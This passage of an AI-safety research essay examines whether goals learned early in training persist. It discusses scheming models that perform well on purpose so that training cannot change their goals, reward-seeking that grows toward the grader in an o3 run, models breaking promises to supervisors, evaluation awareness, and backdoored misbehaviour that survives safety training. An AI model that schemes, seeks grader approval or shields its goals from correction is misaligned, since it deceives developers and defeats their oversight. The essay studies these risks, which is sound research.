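Carlsmith gives two examples in which longer training erases a model's early goals, with opposite results. Training might first produce a schemer with long-term, power-seeking goals, then turn it into a model that cares only about its reward on the current task, because such a model needs less reasoning. Or training might first produce the reward-seeker, then turn it into a schemer, because the schemer's goal is simpler. Even someone who is sure that long training erases early goals therefore needs to know which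 advantage is larger, which Carlsmith's argument doesn't establish.

He then sets the conditional aside and assumes that the order of learning can have a lasting influence. He thinks most discussion of scheming tacitly assumes this too, since the usual story is that a schemer appears fairly early and then keeps training from changing its goals. It could plausibly do so because it performs well on purpose, which leaves training little to correct.

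An early goal could lead to scheming in two ways. First, a model might happen to acquire an ambitious long-term goal that goes along with good performance. Training can still remove this goal until the model has situational awareness, meaning that it understands that it is in training and what that implies. After that, the goal can itself motivate good performance. Second, the model might become aware while its goal still earns less than the full reward, and training might then change the goal to the nearest one that earns more. So many goals would motivate scheming that one of them may be close to the model's current goal.

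Carlsmith has two doubts about the nearest-goal story. First, earlier training has already pushed the model toward what developers reward, so the intended goal may be close too. A model that collects round gold objects needs only a small correction to collect gold coins. Second, gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which has to increase the reward. Changing "gold coins in this task" to "gold coins for all time" might increase the reward once complete, but if caring about a slightly longer period doesn't, no gradient pushes the model toward the long-term goal. The model would then be like the copying model with two hidden neurons, which had a level path to another solution but nothing to push it along that path.

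### When two goals earn the same reward

If an honest model and a schemer give the same output in every training situation, any loss or reward that depends only on outputs is equal for both, so it cannot favor either.

*The behavioral selection model* likens training to Bayesian updating, in which evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses. In the simplest version of this picture, each training situation multiplies the odds of goal A against goal B by a fixed ratio *r*, so that after *n* situations

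$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_0 \times r^{\,n}$$

With *r* = 1.001, about 7,000 situations are enough to overturn starting odds of 1,000 to 1 against A. With *r* = 1, the odds never change, so whatever gave B its early lead still decides the outcome, however long training runs. Carlsmith's conditional therefore holds easily for goals that earn even slightly different rewards, but fails for goals that earn the same reward unless something else separates them.

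Developers can sometimes make two goals earn different rewards by changing the training data. In an experiment that Hubinger describes, an agent learned to run to the right-hand edge of the screen instead of fetching a gold coin, because the coin was always at that edge. If developers move the coin, running to the edge no longer earns the reward. This doesn't work on a schemer, which has already learned that the developers want the coin and will fetch it wherever they put it.

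In practice the tie is unlikely to be exact. A schemer may lose reward by misjudging what its developers want or by acting on its real goal too soon. But training can correct such mistakes by improving the model's judgment of what earns reward, without changing its goal. The schemer's extra reasoning may also lower its reward slightly by using capacity that the model could have used to do better work. If the network has capacity to spare, the extra reasoning only makes its weights more complicated.

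If the automated grader that scores a model's outputs in reinforcement learning is flawed, it breaks the tie in favor of the wrong goal. When it rewards something the developers did not intend, a model that seeks its approval scores higher than one that does what they wanted, and more training strengthens the approval-seeking. The in-context learning that Singh and colleagues studied likewise faded because another strategy fit the data slightly better.

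If two goals produce identical behavior, only a regularizer or some other inductive bias can favor one over the other. Weight decay would favor the goal that produces the behavior with smaller weights. In Hubinger's grokking example, memorizing needed much larger weights than the general rule. There is no comparable measurement for honest and scheming goals. In the bracket experiments of Li, Wattenberg and colleagues, some networks ended up counting brackets and others checking their nesting, even though all were trained with the same weight decay.

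Even if regularization favors one goal over another, it takes time to move the network toward that goal. If a goal forms during reinforcement learning, the rest of the run may do very little to erase it, because weight decay barely acts at the low learning rates used in that stage. A barrier between the two goals would slow the change further. A network partway between them might serve neither well, so its reward would fall before it recovered.

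### When a model produces its own training data

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model learns only from what it tries, so an early habit influences all the data it later trains on.

A model that chooses between two strategies shows how much this can slow things down. Let *p* be the probability that it tries the better one, and Δ the difference in their average reward. If the model sets its probabilities with one adjustable score per strategy, as is standard, then following the gradient of the expected reward gives

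$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where *t* is again the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. One factor of *p*(1 − *p*) appears because a rarely tried strategy contributes little to the gradient, and the other because raising the score of an unlikely choice hardly changes its probability.

With Δ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, a better strategy that the model initially tries 1 percent of the time reaches 50 percent after about 5,400 steps. If the model initially tries it only 0.01 percent of the time, this takes about 500,000 steps. Longer training does erase the early difference here, but the time it takes is roughly inversely proportional to the starting probability, and a strategy that the model never tries gets no direct reinforcement. Practical methods rescale the rewards, which changes these numbers. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*,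 which examines how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result, calls a related pattern "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

If two strategies earn the same reward, the formula gives no average shift toward either one. Training on small samples still moves the model at random, and a chance run of good scores for one strategy makes it more common in the next round of data. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes the same effect for goals, where well-rewarded behavior strengthens the motivation behind it at the expense of other motivations. On this account, training would strengthen a schemer's motivation to scheme if it does excellent work.

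In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a model on rewards it gave itself. Qwen3.5-2B, a chat model with about 2 billion weights, answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, and chose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. Zhong ran the training 60 times for 600 steps each, using 30 random seeds for each of two versions of the grading question. Every run used the same prompts in the same order.

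Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. After training, the identity it gave varied by run, from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. In one kind of run, the model learned to declare its answers complete and worthy of full marks. Models from many runs also claimed to have feelings, though Zhong warns that a number of them answered yes to almost any question.

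Zhong calls this a toy project, and ordinary training has an outside grader that would penalize most of these results. The runs were also too short to show whether the personas would last. They do show how far feedback can make runs diverge when the reward doesn't keep them similar. An outside grader doesn't keep goals similar either if different goals lead to the same answers.

A model could also influence its training on purpose. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports transcripts in which the model reasoned, unprompted, that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. In these examples, it seemed to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. The same reasoning could protect a bad goal, and a schemer would need it to preserve its goals through training. The transcripts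 don't show that the model steered any training update.

In his talk, Hubinger was asked whether this kind of training changes his argument, and he thought it basically did not. He suggested counting everything as training until the model first has a chance to do catastrophic harm that its developers could not correct in time. Until then, a deceptive model and an honest one behave the same. This is a reasonable answer to whether training can distinguish between the two, but it leaves open whether feedback increases an early advantage for one of them.

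### A run that moved toward its grader

Reward-seeking is easier to measure than scheming, although a reward-seeker also looks like an honest model whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader prefers one style of code and that users, or the company's leadership, prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences were swapped. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens, and the documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models respond. If each copy then writes code in the style it associates with the grader, the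 original model was putting its grader's preferences first.

The swap is necessary because a simpler version failed. When the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties probably wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues tested the final method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party each time on short programming tasks.

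They then applied it to several stages of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, which trained for capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader as the run went on. When the documents put two other parties in conflict, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

The clearest example is a test in which a model has promised its supervisor something and can finish the task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it broke the promise, each from about 300 attempts:

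| Stage of the run | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The log-odds of a rate *R* are ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)), which keeps differences comparable when rates are near 0 or 100 percent. The differences are more informative than the rates themselves, because the documents seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. At the early stage, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its level without them.

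This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can keep changing what a model responds to long after training begins. It is weak evidence that different runs converge, because all the stages come from one run, and nobody knows how a run with a different early history would have ended up. The test also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal, so it can't show whether the model was scheming at either stage.

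The trend may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect, though this was a single project done during a training course. The results may differ because the models' training tasks reward cheating at different rates. Højmark and colleagues found an average shift toward the grader of 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on its tests, compared with 33 in the ordinary model.

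### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* offers one way to calculate such trends. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a fixed set of possible answers, let *s* be the amount of the trait in an answer, and *w* the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The average trait then changes by exactly

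$$\bar s_{\text{new}}-\bar s_{\text{old}}=\operatorname{Cov}(w,s)$$

If half of a model's answers show a trait, and an update makes those answers 10 percent more likely and the others 10 percent less likely, the share showing the trait rises from 50 to 55 percent. This can happen even if the grader doesn't reward or detect the trait. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt, traits that played no part in the reward became more common when they accompanied high-scoring actions and less common when they accompanied low-scoring ones.

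The equation is also another way to state the equal-reward argument. If a goal doesn't change the model's answers, it isn't systematically correlated with reward, so training puts no steady pressure on it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to propose that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a training run consists of a million attempts spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced on about 1,000 attempts, while reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and doing it, can be reinforced on all million. With only 10 kinds of task, the trick could be reinforced on about 100,000 attempts.

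In the toy model, reward-seeking wins if the environments are varied enough, even when it starts out very unlikely. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the line between winning and losing is nearly straight, so each tenfold cut in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor. A reader of *Physics of RL* notes that this result requires learning to seek reward in one environment to strengthen reward-seeking in others. If reinforcement stays local, the general strategy loses its advantage. Real training is certainly varied, with around a million environments according to Lambert (2026) in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*.

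If the hypothesis is right, it supports Carlsmith's conditional on whether a model ends up thinking about its grader. A model could begin reinforcement learning with almost no tendency to do this and still end up doing it, whatever its earlier training had been. The hypothesis doesn't predict whether a model becomes a sincere reward-seeker or a schemer, because both work out what the grader rewards in every environment, so early training could still determine which of the two it becomes.

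### Behavior that survives safety training

Researchers have also deliberately trained models to misbehave and then tried to train the behavior away. In several studies, the misbehavior survived safety training, at least in some situations. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, describes models that seemed almost entirely well behaved in ordinary tests after corrective training, but the original misbehavior often came back when a prompt resembled the context in which the model had learned it.

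The equal-loss argument would predict this. Safety training corrects what a model does on the prompts it contains. If the misbehavior appears only on other prompts, models with and without it get the same score, and more of the same training won't necessarily remove the difference. Developers may make such prompt-dependent misbehavior more likely by alternating between several kinds of training. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* lists "conditional policies" among the possible results, where a model learns separate behavior for environments it can tell apart.

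The studies show that a hidden difference can last, but not that one would arise without anyone planting it. Their later training was also limited, so they give only a lower bound on how long forgetting takes. Forgetting would probably be much faster if the later training included prompts that resemble the original context, but developers would have to know what that context was.

### What a check midway through training can show

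If Carlsmith's conditional holds, developers can infer little about a finished model from the goal it has midway through training. They would learn more by studying what the reward and the regularizers favor, and by testing the model after training ends.

If early goals lock in, developers should check a model's goals before it becomes situationally aware. Until then, a model with a bad goal will act on it, so developers can see the behavior and penalize it. Carlsmith expects this to be hard. Developers may not think of every goal they should test for, or know when the model becomes aware, and a model that has learned to predict text may already be close to that point. A model may also acquire a dangerous goal only later, when it starts to reflect on its goals.

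The o3 run is a reason to check a model repeatedly during training. At the early stage, the two versions of the promise test differed by 16 percentage points, which gave little indication that the gap would later reach 78 points. Reading the model's reasoning would not have been enough to detect the change, because the two checkpoints wrote about graders at nearly the same rate, in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. Behavioral tests can be unreliable too. According to OpenAI, models' awareness that they are being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests.

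Some features of reinforcement learning are easier to forecast. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models and 10 training methods and found that one simple pattern in the weight changes accounts for over 99 percent of the gain in reasoning performance and grows almost linearly during training. By extrapolating this pattern from an early stretch of the run, they sped up training by as much as 2.5 times while keeping more than 96 percent of the performance. If goals changed as steadily, checking them midway through training would help forecast a model's later goals. But the study measured performance on reasoning tasks, and models with different goals can perform equally well. In Qin and colleagues' grammar experiments, all the runs followed the word-order rule when the loss leveled off, and some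 switched only later.

A developer who finds a bad goal midway through training could retrain the model from an earlier saved copy with a different random seed. That would help if the goal came from chance events early in the run. If training favors the goal strongly enough, the second run will produce it too, and the developer would have to change the data, the reward or the regularizer to prevent it.
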